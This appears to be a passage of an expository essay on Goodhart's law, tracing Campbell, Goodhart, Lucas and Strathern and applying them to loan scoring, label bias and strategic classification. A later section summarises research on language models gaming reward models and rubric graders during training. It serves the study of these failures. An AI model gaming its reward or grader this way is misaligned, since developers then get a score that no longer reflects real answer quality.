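# Goodhart's Law and Learned Models: How People Shape Their Inputs to Raise a Model's Score

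## Scoring people with learned models, and what Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control or reward behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and later writers have applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and universities. It matters for machine learning because lenders, employers and other institutions use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a good review. The people being scored usually supply some of the model's input and have some choice about how they supply it.

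A seller who expects a surveyor can paint over a damp wall. The house then looks better to the surveyor but is just as damp. Similarly, a person's score can rise even if the quality it stands for hasn't improved.

### From past cases to a decision

A learned model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples. A lender, for example, might have records of 10,000 past borrowers, 8,000 of whom repaid. Each record contains facts from the time of the loan: the number of late payments in the previous two years, the share of the credit-card limit in use, and the years in the current job. These facts are the features. Repayment is the target, the outcome that the lender cares about but cannot observe when deciding whether to lend.

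Fitting a model means finding how much weight to give each feature. A common method, logistic regression, adds the features up and then converts the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁ × (late payments) + w₂ × (share of limit in use) + w₃ × (years in job)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, compares each borrower's p with what that borrower did, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded outcomes as probable as it can. Larger models replace the weighted sum with a far more complicated function, and some take whole documents as input, but the fitting follows the same pattern.

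Suppose the result is b = 2.0, with weights of −0.6 for each late payment, −2.0 for the share of the limit in use and +0.1 for each year in the job. An applicant with one late payment, 80% of the limit in use and three years in the job gets z = 2.0 − 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.1, and so p of about 0.52. This p is the score, a measure the lender uses in place of the repayment it cannot yet see. The weights reflect correlations among past borrowers, and the fitting does not show whether a high card balance causes people to default or merely accompanies a tight budget.

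The lender turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold. If a good loan earns the lender 150 and a bad one costs it 450, the lender breaks even where 150p = 450(1 − p), with p the probability that the loan is good. This gives p = 0.75, so the lender refuses the applicant who scored 0.52.

Before relying on the score, a careful lender fits the weights on 8,000 of the borrowers, scores the other 2,000, and checks whether about 80% of those with scores near 0.8 repaid. A good result is evidence that the score works, but only for people who resemble those borrowers. Later applicants may stop resembling them in two ways. First, the mix of applicants may change, for example because a recession brings in more people with heavy card debt. Each person's score may then still be right, even if the lender refuses more applicants. Second, the relation between features and repayment may change,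 so that people who use 20% of their limit no longer repay as often as such people used to. The test cannot reveal this second kind of change in advance, because the 2,000 borrowers come from the same period as the other 8,000.

Until now, this lender has lent to everyone who asked, so no borrower had a reason to adjust a card balance to get a loan. Data from people who had no reason to shape it is clean data, which real lenders seldom have.

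Then the lender announces that loans will depend on the score and explains what goes into it. The refused applicant borrows from a brother for a week, pays the card down from 80% of the limit to 20% just before the card company reports the balance, and applies again. Now z = 1.3 and p is about 0.79, well above the approval cutoff. If the week's borrowing did nothing to the applicant's finances, the true chance of repayment is still 0.52. Suppose that half of the people who now present this record got there in the same way, and that the other half always had low balances. Together they repay about 66% of the time. Although the lender's test was sound and nobody lied to it, it loses about 57 on each of these loans, where it had expected a profit.

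### Campbell: the indicator and the activity behind it

This worry predates Goodhart's law. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wanted governments to test social programmes as experiments and drop those that failed, which meant relying on official statistics to measure the results. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) warned that public use of these statistics would lead officials to change their record-keeping for political reasons.

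One of Campbell's cases was Chicago, where Orlando Wilson reorganised the police. Reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply. Wilson had predicted this because he had also changed how the police recorded crime. Campbell thought Wilson could hardly have kept the old system, because patrolmen who resented him could have produced an apparent crime wave by recording complaints they had been leaving out. The homicide count barely changed, presumably because a killing is harder to leave out of the records than a minor theft. Popular versions of the law tend to omit that some figures are easier to distort than others.

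Campbell also worried that officials would pursue the indicator instead of the problem it imperfectly reflects. Germany's 1900 change to its divorce law shifted the divorce rate, but he thought it unlikely to have improved marital harmony. It only made the divorce rate a poorer guide to unhappy marriages.

A decade later Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, turned these concerns into general laws. The more decision-makers rely on a number, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it damages the activity it is meant to track. The first effect can occur without the second, as when a school alters its pupils' marks but teaches as before. If the school drops everything except practice for the test, both occur. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana where both happened. Private contractors, who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores,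 taught the answers to questions from the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests were good indicators under ordinary teaching but very easy to corrupt once the scores became the goal.

Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. His best example, again from Chicago, compares the vote with the census. Vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while for a long time hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

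### Goodhart: the regularity that collapses

Goodhart came to the subject from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose the quantity of money as an intermediate target. It can be measured in several ways, depending on which bank deposits are included, and each country picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. In Britain, work by Goodhart and Andrew Crockett in 1970 had found quite a stable relationship between the two, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018).

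By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wildly varying interest rates would explain some of that. But Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the totals that central banks had chosen as targets. He told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and was surprised when people began to use it seriously.

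Chance could explain part of the observation. Anyone who picks the best-fitting of several series should expect its fit to get worse afterwards, because some of the good fit was luck. Campbell had warned reformers about this problem. It could explain why the chosen totals lost the most reliability, but not why they would end up less reliable than the totals the banks had passed over. Goodhart's recollection doesn't make clear which of the two happened.

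Goodhart's remark is also more modest than its reputation suggests. It includes the words "tend to", which are missing from a later version that *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* quotes from his 1984 text. Nor did he accuse anyone of cheating. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, point out that the original formulation does not use the word "gaming", which became current in economics and public administration only in the early 2000s. People commonly use that word for conduct that stops short of lying, such as the applicant paying down a card for a week, much as tax avoidance stops short of tax evasion.

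### Lucas: why the behaviour changes

The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the reasoning that Goodhart's aside lacked. Governments in the 1970s compared policies by running them through large econometric models, which are systems of equations that economists fit to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such comparisons were invalid. He reduced the case to a syllogism: the equations describe people's decisions, and people's best decisions depend on the policy they face, so a change of policy changes the equations.

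If we leave out random shocks, the standard approach modeled next year's economy as F(y, x, θ), where y is the current state of the economy, x is what the government does, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Changing λ therefore changes θ, and the old estimates no longer apply.

He gave the example of a temporary surcharge on income tax. Past data might show that households spend a steady share of their after-tax income, and a model that assumes this share would predict a sharp fall in spending. But households that plan around their expected long-term earnings will hardly cut back for a tax they know will end. The share they spend jumps at once, so the model predicts too large a fall.

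Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasts were very good, but he argued that success at forecasting is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The lender's test on 2,000 held-back borrowers showed that its model could forecast, but the lender's announcement is a new policy. Lucas thought economists have some hope of estimating how people will respond when a government changes its rules openly and people understand the change, but very little when it changes them piecemeal and without explanation. If the same is true of lending, the announcement that gives applicants a reason to adjust also makes their adjustment easier to predict.

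### Strathern: the sentence everyone quotes

The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad one, and had blamed the modern invention of accountability. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any particular student.

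Strathern's sentence is memorable partly because it leaves out qualifications, including "tend to" and any hint of how fast or how far the measure declines. The word "target" can also mislead. Strathern uses it to mean a number that people try to hit, but in machine learning it means the outcome that a model is supposed to predict. For the lender's model, that outcome is repayment. The score becomes a target in Strathern's sense on the day of the announcement.

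### What the versions predict for the lender

These statements predict different things about the loan score. Goodhart's remark implies that low card balances will become a less reliable sign of repayment. Campbell's laws also imply that the balances on applications will reflect people's finances less truthfully, and that people will borrow in worse ways, for instance by taking out a costly short-term loan to look solvent. Lucas's argument explains these changes by the fact that people have reason to choose different balances once a loan depends on them. This doesn't require dishonesty. The argument covers an applicant who permanently cuts card debt as well as one who borrows from a brother for a week to pay it down.

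A statistical pattern can break down even if the people it describes don't respond to it. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes a classroom where pupils near the front get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest pupils to the front, the link between seat and grade will probably vanish, though no pupil has tried to exploit it. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where pupils sit, they will compete for the front row, and grades will be a worse measure of what they have learned. Manheim associates the first failure with Goodhart and the second with Campbell. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide such failures into more categories and suggest that the law has been stretched so far that its meaning is unclear.

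Goodhart saw that his law goes further than Lucas's critique in one way, because it also covers the authorities that set a target. They like to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation when they notice it. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of approvals has little reason to ask why an applicant's card balance recently fell.

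None of this proves that the lender's score will fail. Campbell's evidence was mostly anecdote, Goodhart's law began as a joke, and Lucas showed that behaviour will change, but not that every change makes a given measure worse. For the lender to lose money in the way described, several conditions must hold. The score must be an imperfect stand-in for repayment. Applicants must want the loan enough to change what they present, and must know or guess which changes help. Those changes must raise the score without raising the chance of repayment to match, and enough applicants must make them that the features predict repayment less well than before. Any of these conditions can fail, and a lender has some control over several of them.

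## The measure and the target

An applicant can raise a score without becoming a better borrower only if the score can differ from the quality it is meant to measure. In most real systems the two differ before any applicant reacts, because of choices the lender made when it built the model.

### Target, label and feature

So far "repayment" has meant both what the lender wants and what its records show, but these are different. The lender's target is full repayment of the loan, perhaps over five years. It can't wait five years for its data, so suppose it marked each of its 10,000 past loans as good if the borrower had not defaulted within twelve months. That mark is the label, the recorded outcome that the computer learns to predict.

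Suppose 600 of the 8,000 borrowers with a good mark defaulted in the second year or later. Even a rule that predicted the label perfectly would approve those 600 bad loans. If these defaults were spread evenly across all kinds of borrower, the lender could correct for them by lowering every score slightly. But if most of the 600 were people who had lived on savings for the first year, the score would be too high for that group, and no test against the twelve-month label would reveal the error.

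The features predict the label imperfectly too. About a fifth of the people who score 0.79 default, and their records look just like everyone else's at that score. A feature is also only a sign of a borrower's circumstances. The card balance is measured on one day, while repayment depends on how much money the household has left each month. Applicants who adjust what they present mostly change the features, because they can do so before they apply.

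In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight widely used systems that predict people's futures and found at least partial evidence of a gap between label and target in every one. (They call the label the "target variable" and the target the "construct".) Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their models predict who will be arrested. Employers want good workers, but hiring models may predict a salesperson's sales, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, or a tutor's ratings from clients. Social scientists also rely on such stand-ins, usually to study groups, but Wang and colleagues think the mismatch matters more when an institution uses the prediction to decide about one person.

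### A health score that predicted cost

The gap between measure and target can be large even when nobody games the measure, as a case from American health care shows. Many health systems use a commercial score to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such score for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The target was the need for care, but the label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

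The score predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, the hospital's cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attributed to barriers to getting care and to how doctors and patients interact. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers also simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

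The researchers then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. Yet the models performed similarly on most tests of accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because a doctor has to record a condition before a model can count it, but blood-pressure and blood-sugar readings supported the same conclusion. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health.

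More data may not close such a gap, and can widen it. Suppose the lender's label is whether a loan went to a debt collector, and that its northern branch calls in collectors when a payment is 30 days late, while its southern branch waits 90 days. Two applicants, one from each branch, have each had one loan go to collectors. The northern applicant was probably in less trouble, because being 30 days late was enough to send the loan to collectors. If the lender adds the branch to the features, its model will predict the label better, since northern loans go to collectors more often. But the model will also give a worse score to the northern applicant, who is probably the better risk.

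Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved a general version of this for arrests and neighbourhoods. Roughly, a feature does harm if, among people who are alike in the other features, it goes up with the label and down with the target, or the reverse. The lender can check the first relation in its records but usually can't check the second, because it has no data on the target. For the same reason, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate the true offending of the 25,918 people in their arrest data. If the label differs from the target only by unrelated noise, the usual advice holds and more features generally help.

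### Four ways a measure fails

The gap between the measure and the target does more damage once someone uses the measure to select cases. Garrabrant listed four mechanisms by which this happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave a simple model of each. In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot see the target and admits only cases whose measure exceeds a threshold, as the lender does at 0.75.

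Regressional Goodhart is the plainest mechanism. If the measure equals the target plus noise, picking high measures also picks lucky noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect. If target and noise are independent, both follow a bell curve and the noise averages zero, then

expected target = average + (measure − average) × V(target) / (V(target) + V(noise))

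where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the lender wants to know an applicant's usual spare income, which averages 500 a month across applicants with a standard deviation of 200. It looks at one month's bank statement, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 200. The fraction is then one half. An applicant whose statement shows 900 can be expected to have 500 + 400 × ½ = 700. The lender is disappointed if it took the statement at face value, but it was still right to prefer this applicant to one whose statement showed 700, who can be expected to have 600. A model fitted to past repayment has already learned to discount noisy features in this way, so a score of 0.79 needs no further discount while the noise stays the same.

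In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relation no longer holds. Under the lender's model, even an applicant with no late payments and an unused card needs 26 years in the same job to score above 0.99. Suppose the lender sends its best offer to everyone above 0.99. Nearly all its past borrowers had been in their jobs for less than 15 years, and in that range each extra year went with better repayment. But many of the people who get the offer will soon retire on a smaller income. If 70% of those who get the offer repay, the lender loses 30 per loan on the applicants it rated highest. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change of regime, because retirement alters the relation itself. They separate it from cases where the model was too simple, such as a straight line that missed how the benefit of long tenure had been levelling off all along.

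Causal Goodhart requires the decision-maker to change the measure or its causes. Suppose the lender also issues the refused applicant's card, on which he owes 800 out of a limit of 1,000. The lender has noticed that people who use little of their limit repay well, so it raises his limit to 4,000. He has done nothing and still owes 800, but he now uses only 20% of his limit, and his score rises from 0.52 to 0.79, as it did when he borrowed from his brother.

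A similar danger arises when a past intervention shaped the label. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital treated them on an ordinary ward because of their low scores, it would remove the care that had produced those scores.

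Adversarial Goodhart involves another person or firm with different aims, such as the applicant who borrows from his brother for a week. If the others with his new record always had low balances, the lender starts losing money on the group once roughly one in seven of its members got that record by borrowing for a week.

People can also exploit the other mechanisms, for example by choosing which noise the lender sees, which makes a regressional error larger. Suppose the lender lets applicants choose which of their last twelve bank statements to send. Everyone sends a genuine statement from their best month. If the monthly noise is independent, the chosen statement overstates usual spare income by about 330 on average. A lender that still applies the discount of one half will overestimate the average applicant's usual spare income by about 160.

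Only the adversarial mechanism requires a person to respond to the measure. Regressional and extremal failures can result from selection alone, and a causal failure requires the decision-maker to act. A lender therefore can't conclude that applicants have gamed the score just because its approved loans do badly.

### Overfitting, distribution shift and adversarial examples

Three better-known problems in machine learning resemble this one. Overfitting happens when a rule picks up accidents of its sample. The lender's computer might find that all 40 borrowers from one postcode repaid, by luck, and give that postcode a large weight. The score would then be more accurate for the 8,000 borrowers used for fitting than for the 2,000 held back, and the lender would notice before it approved anyone. Gao and colleagues call overfitting a special case of Goodhart's law, in which performance on the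 sample is the measure and performance on new cases is the target. That fits the definition, but testing on held-back borrowers doesn't reveal how applicants will respond to the score. They choose their inputs after the computer has chosen a rule, and records of earlier borrowers can't show what they will choose.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Much of it has nothing to do with the score. Wang and colleagues mention a tool for pre-trial decisions that was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. At some courts that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the tool's thresholds led them to detain too many people. They also mention the online lender Upstart, which sees defaults only among people who got loans but has to score everyone else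 as well.

A rough test for separating such cases from Goodhart's law is whether the same change would have happened if the lender had calculated the scores but never used them. The recession would still have happened, but the brother would not have made the week's loan. Some cases fall in between. If members of a group stop applying for jobs because they expect a hiring model to misjudge them, the model has changed who applies, although nobody has changed what they present.

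An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong output. In the standard case, the attacker alters a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the model labels it as something else. The model is wrong about what the picture shows. The lender's model, by contrast, has the correct card balance of 20%, but it can wrongly infer from that balance that the applicant will repay. The inference may still hold if the applicant cleared the debt for good.

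### Does Goodhart's law need an adversary?

In *The Goodhart Game*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, John_Maxwell (2019) objected that comparing Goodhart's law with adversarial examples misleads people. He argued that in Goodhart's law, something selects an input to maximise a score, and the model may happen to be wrong about that input. Nobody is searching for inputs that the model handles badly.

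Maxwell thought that guarding against a determined attacker sets an impossible standard. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has a second model that is right 99.9% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. The attacker's model is correct on about 10 out of 11 of these, so nearly all of them are usable attacks, and only a perfect model would be safe. He proposed a different test, in which a program is given noisy examples of a function and has to pick an input whose true value is high, or abstain if its confidence is low. The attack is then an odd special case of this test, in which someone has narrowed the choice to two inputs and chosen one of them to deceive the program.

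Maxwell is right that selection is enough, as the regressional and extremal cases show. But selecting on a noisy measure is usually no worse than not selecting at all. *Constructing Goodhart*, another essay on the forum, quotes Maxwell as writing that if the measure is the target plus unrelated noise of constant size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". The essay argues that real harm needs a trade-off. In the old story, Soviet planners judged a factory by the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A badly run factory could have made more nails without making them worse, but once it had made all the easy improvements, it could raise the number only by making the nails smaller or weaker.

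A reader's comment under the essay reduces this to two variables, which can describe a household as well as a factory. Let x be the effort a household puts into keeping a low card balance and y the effort it puts into an emergency fund, which the lender can't see. The household's means limit it to x² + y² ≤ 2, and its chance of repaying rises with x + y. While it has means to spare, it can raise x without lowering y, and the lender gains. The total is highest, at 2, when x and y are both 1. If the household raises x to about 1.41 to please the lender, y has to fall to 0 and the total drops to about 1.41, so the household becomes a worse risk without meaning the lender any harm.

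"Adversary" is too strong a word for the applicant who borrows from his brother. He doesn't want the lender to lose money, and would presumably be just as happy to get the loan by improving his finances. But his choice also differs from noise, which affects good and bad risks alike, because the people with the most reason to pay down a card for a week are those the lender would otherwise refuse.

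This can reverse the ranking. If half of the people who use 20% of their limit got there by borrowing for a week, the group scores 0.79 but repays only about 66% of the time. Applicants with the same record who use 35% of their limit score 0.73, which is too low to get a loan, so nobody borrows for a week to reach 35%. About 73% of them would have repaid, so the lender refuses a group that is more likely to repay than the one it accepts. The independent, bell-shaped noise in the bank-statement example could not reverse the ranking, because a higher measure there always means a higher expected target.

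Applicants also differ from noise because they adjust again when the lender moves its threshold, which makes lending a game between the two sides. The lender has to decide about whoever applies, whatever their record, so it can't use one of Maxwell's remedies. He suggested that a system with many options could often choose one that already has a good recorded result.

Maxwell's description fits an AI system in training better than it fits a loan applicant. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell.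 When they simply picked the best-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/2β. Here d measures how far the selected answers had moved from the original model's, and α and β are fitted constants. They chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. By that rule, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where a grader checked medical answers against a list of criteria, the training score climbed to 72% while an independent score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps in and then declined. Sometimes the true score doesn't rise even at first.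 In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, say that most known cases of this kind are harmless, but they prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe.

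The language model in training and the loan applicant face the same two gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated them experimentally. The first gap is between the grader and the criteria. On medical questions with a weak grader, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger grader did not close the second gap, between the criteria and good answers. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who ignored them preferred the original. A lender likewise leaves the second gap open if it gets better at predicting twelve-month default but keeps that label as its target. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*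 (2026) describes a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and training as increasingly exploiting the bias. Applicants who learn which features the lender overrates exploit the bias in its score in the same way.

The comparison has limits. A language model in training receives a score for each of thousands of answers, whereas an applicant may see only one or two decisions. The applicant also has to find the money to change a balance and live with the result, burdens the model doesn't have. Applicants have always been able to manipulate a score deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not expect the models they used in 2022 to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. A developer with some independent check on quality can stop training near the peak, but a lender can't make applicants stop. How far they go depends on what the loan is worth to them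 and what each change costs.

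## Why using a score changes what people present

The refused applicant has to pay off 600 to bring his card balance down to 20% of the limit. If getting the loan is worth 300 to him, and borrowing 600 from his brother for a week costs him 20 in interest and goodwill, he will borrow the money and pay down the card. If his only available lender charged 350, he would leave the balance alone, and his application would not change.

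This comparison is at the centre of the argument that a score gets worse once loans or jobs depend on it. The argument has five premises:

1. The decision matters to the applicant.
2. The applicant has some idea of what raises the score.
3. The applicant can change the input for less than the decision is worth.
4. The change leaves the target as it was.
5. Some applicants change their input more than others, so the changes do not cancel out.

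If all five hold, the score predicts the target less well in use than it did in testing.

A change in what people present does not by itself harm the lender. If every score rose by 0.1, the lender could raise its threshold by 0.1 and make the same decisions. People change what they present only if the decision is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes, and computer scientists have built a mathematical model based on that condition.

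### A game in which the lender moves first

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players called Jury and Contestant.

In the lending case, Jury is the lender and Contestant is the applicant. The lender moves first and publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each possible record. The applicant studies the rule, then either presents the true record or spends money or effort to present a different one. The lender then applies its rule to the record presented. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits before the other responds. The lender can't change the rule once it has seen the applications, but it can work out in advance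 how applicants will respond.

Let x be the applicant's true record, y the record presented, and c(x, y) the cost of moving from x to y. The rule f gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The applicant chooses the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible, and this choice is the best response. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2. An applicant whose true record is good enough therefore presents it unchanged. Anyone else looks for the cheapest record that the rule accepts, and moves to it if the move costs less than 2. The number 2 only sets the unit of measurement, so a cost of 1 means half of what acceptance is worth.

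The lender wants f(y) to match h(x), the correct decision about the true record. This goal treats every change as cosmetic, since the correct decision stays the same whatever the applicant presents. The model also assumes that applicants know the rule exactly and that the lender knows how much money or effort each change takes them. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes full knowledge of the rule as a useful assumption for studying the worst case, but far from the truth.

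Earlier researchers mostly had spammers and intruders in mind. According to Hardt and colleagues, early work such as *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Nilesh Dalvi and others, treated the contest as zero-sum, with one side's gain being the other's loss. That assumption doesn't suit lending, where both sides gain when a sound borrower gets a loan. Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), had already let the designer of the rule move first. They defined the solution for the sample of cases at hand, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it for the whole population and so also had to prove that a rule fitted to a sample would work on new applicants.

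### A threshold that allows for the response

A small example shows what the lender gains by thinking ahead. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applicants repay exactly when their true score is 0.5 or higher. Unlike the lender's earlier scores, these are not probabilities. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score by d costs 5d. Nobody will spend more than the loan is worth, so nobody raises a score by more than 0.2.

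On clean data, a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes. Once the lender announces it, everyone with a true score between 0.3 and 0.5 pays to reach 0.5 and gets a loan. None of them will repay, and they make up a fifth of all applicants. The lender can avoid this by raising the threshold:

| Threshold | True scores that get a loan | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | 20% | 0% |
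| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.7 | above 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | above 0.6 | 0% | 10% |

The threshold of 0.7 is a simple strategy-robust rule, because the lender has fitted it to the scores it expects people to present. It makes no errors, but applicants with true scores between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have repaid anyway, now have to spend something to raise their scores enough to qualify. Someone at 0.6 spends 0.5, half of what the loan is worth.

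The right threshold depends on how much the loan is worth compared with the cost of a change. If the loan were worth 2, applicants would find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 0.4, and the lender would need a threshold of 0.9 to keep out everyone who defaults. If it were worth 3, they would raise their scores by up to 0.6, and no threshold would keep out everyone who defaults, because even a threshold of 1, the maximum score, would admit everyone who started above 0.4.

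The lender also has to estimate the cost correctly. If raising a score by d actually costs 10d, applicants move by at most 0.1, and a lender using a threshold of 0.7 wrongly rejects everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.6. If nobody responds, the lender wrongly rejects everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, making as many mistakes as with the naive threshold. If half of the applicants can adjust by 0.2 and the other half can't adjust, the lender misjudges a tenth of all applicants at any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

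### Finding the best rule

Real records have many features, so the lender has to choose among a vast number of possible rules. Hardt and colleagues found a class of costs for which this choice is easy. They call a cost separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which gives every record a price. An applicant who moves to a more expensive record pays the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. For example, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for 50 books. In the threshold example, the price of a record is five times its score.

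With a price list, who gets in depends only on the price of the cheapest record the rule accepts. If that price is s, anyone whose own record has a price above s − 2 can afford to move to that record, and nobody else can afford any record the rule accepts. The lender therefore only has to choose s. It can go through its past borrowers, work out who would get in for each possible s, count the mistakes, and keep the s with the fewest.

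The paper's main theorem is that this procedure is nearly optimal. Given enough examples, the resulting rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best possible rule against applicants who respond. For a single fixed target, m examples are enough to come within ε of the best accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The full theorem covers a class of targets at once and adds a term for the complexity of the class. Under the formula, the lender would need about 400,000 past borrowers to be 95% sure of coming within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy, and it has 10,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the procedure may well do better. The procedure also runs quickly even for targets that are computationally hard to learn, because the finer details of the target stop mattering once applicants can change their inputs.

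A nearly optimal rule can still perform poorly. Suppose how hard a record is to obtain is unrelated to whether the applicant will repay. Then, whatever s the lender chooses, the people it approves repay no more often than the people it refuses. If 80% of applicants repay, the lender can do no better than lend to everybody and be right 80% of the time. Under separable costs, when applicants respond to a rule, it can separate good borrowers from bad ones only if the good ones can obtain an acceptable record more easily.

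A single price list for changes to a record doesn't work when applicants differ in which changes are easy for them. One applicant may have a brother with spare cash, while another has an employer who will write a flattering salary letter. Hardt and colleagues extended their procedure to costs that combine several price lists, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of lists. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. This holds even if the lender knows exactly who would repay, because it is still hard to choose which records to accept when a different set of people can reach each one.

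The researchers also tried their procedure on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They kept 15 features and assigned each a rough penalty that a spammer would incur by changing it. The penalty for removing a web address was high, because removing it defeats the purpose of the spam, while the penalty for adding words was a tenth as large. To allow for the designer's mistakes in setting the penalties, they fitted their rule using one set and calculated how spammers would respond under another. The rule was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, even when the calculated changes to the reviews were slight. A mixture of the two methods often did better still. No actual spammers took part, so the experiment shows that the rule can tolerate errors in the penalties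 if people behave roughly as the model assumes. Testing that assumption requires field evidence.

### What happens at a real cut-off

If applicants behaved as in the threshold example, none would present a score between 0.5 and 0.7, and a fifth would present exactly 0.7. Researchers can look for such a gap and pile-up without knowing anyone's true score. Economists have found similar patterns in a Colombian poverty index and in New York school exams. Neither score came from a learned model. The index used a fixed formula to add up points for a household's answers, and teachers marked the exams. These cases are still useful evidence because the reward for crossing a threshold can be just as large when the score isn't learned.

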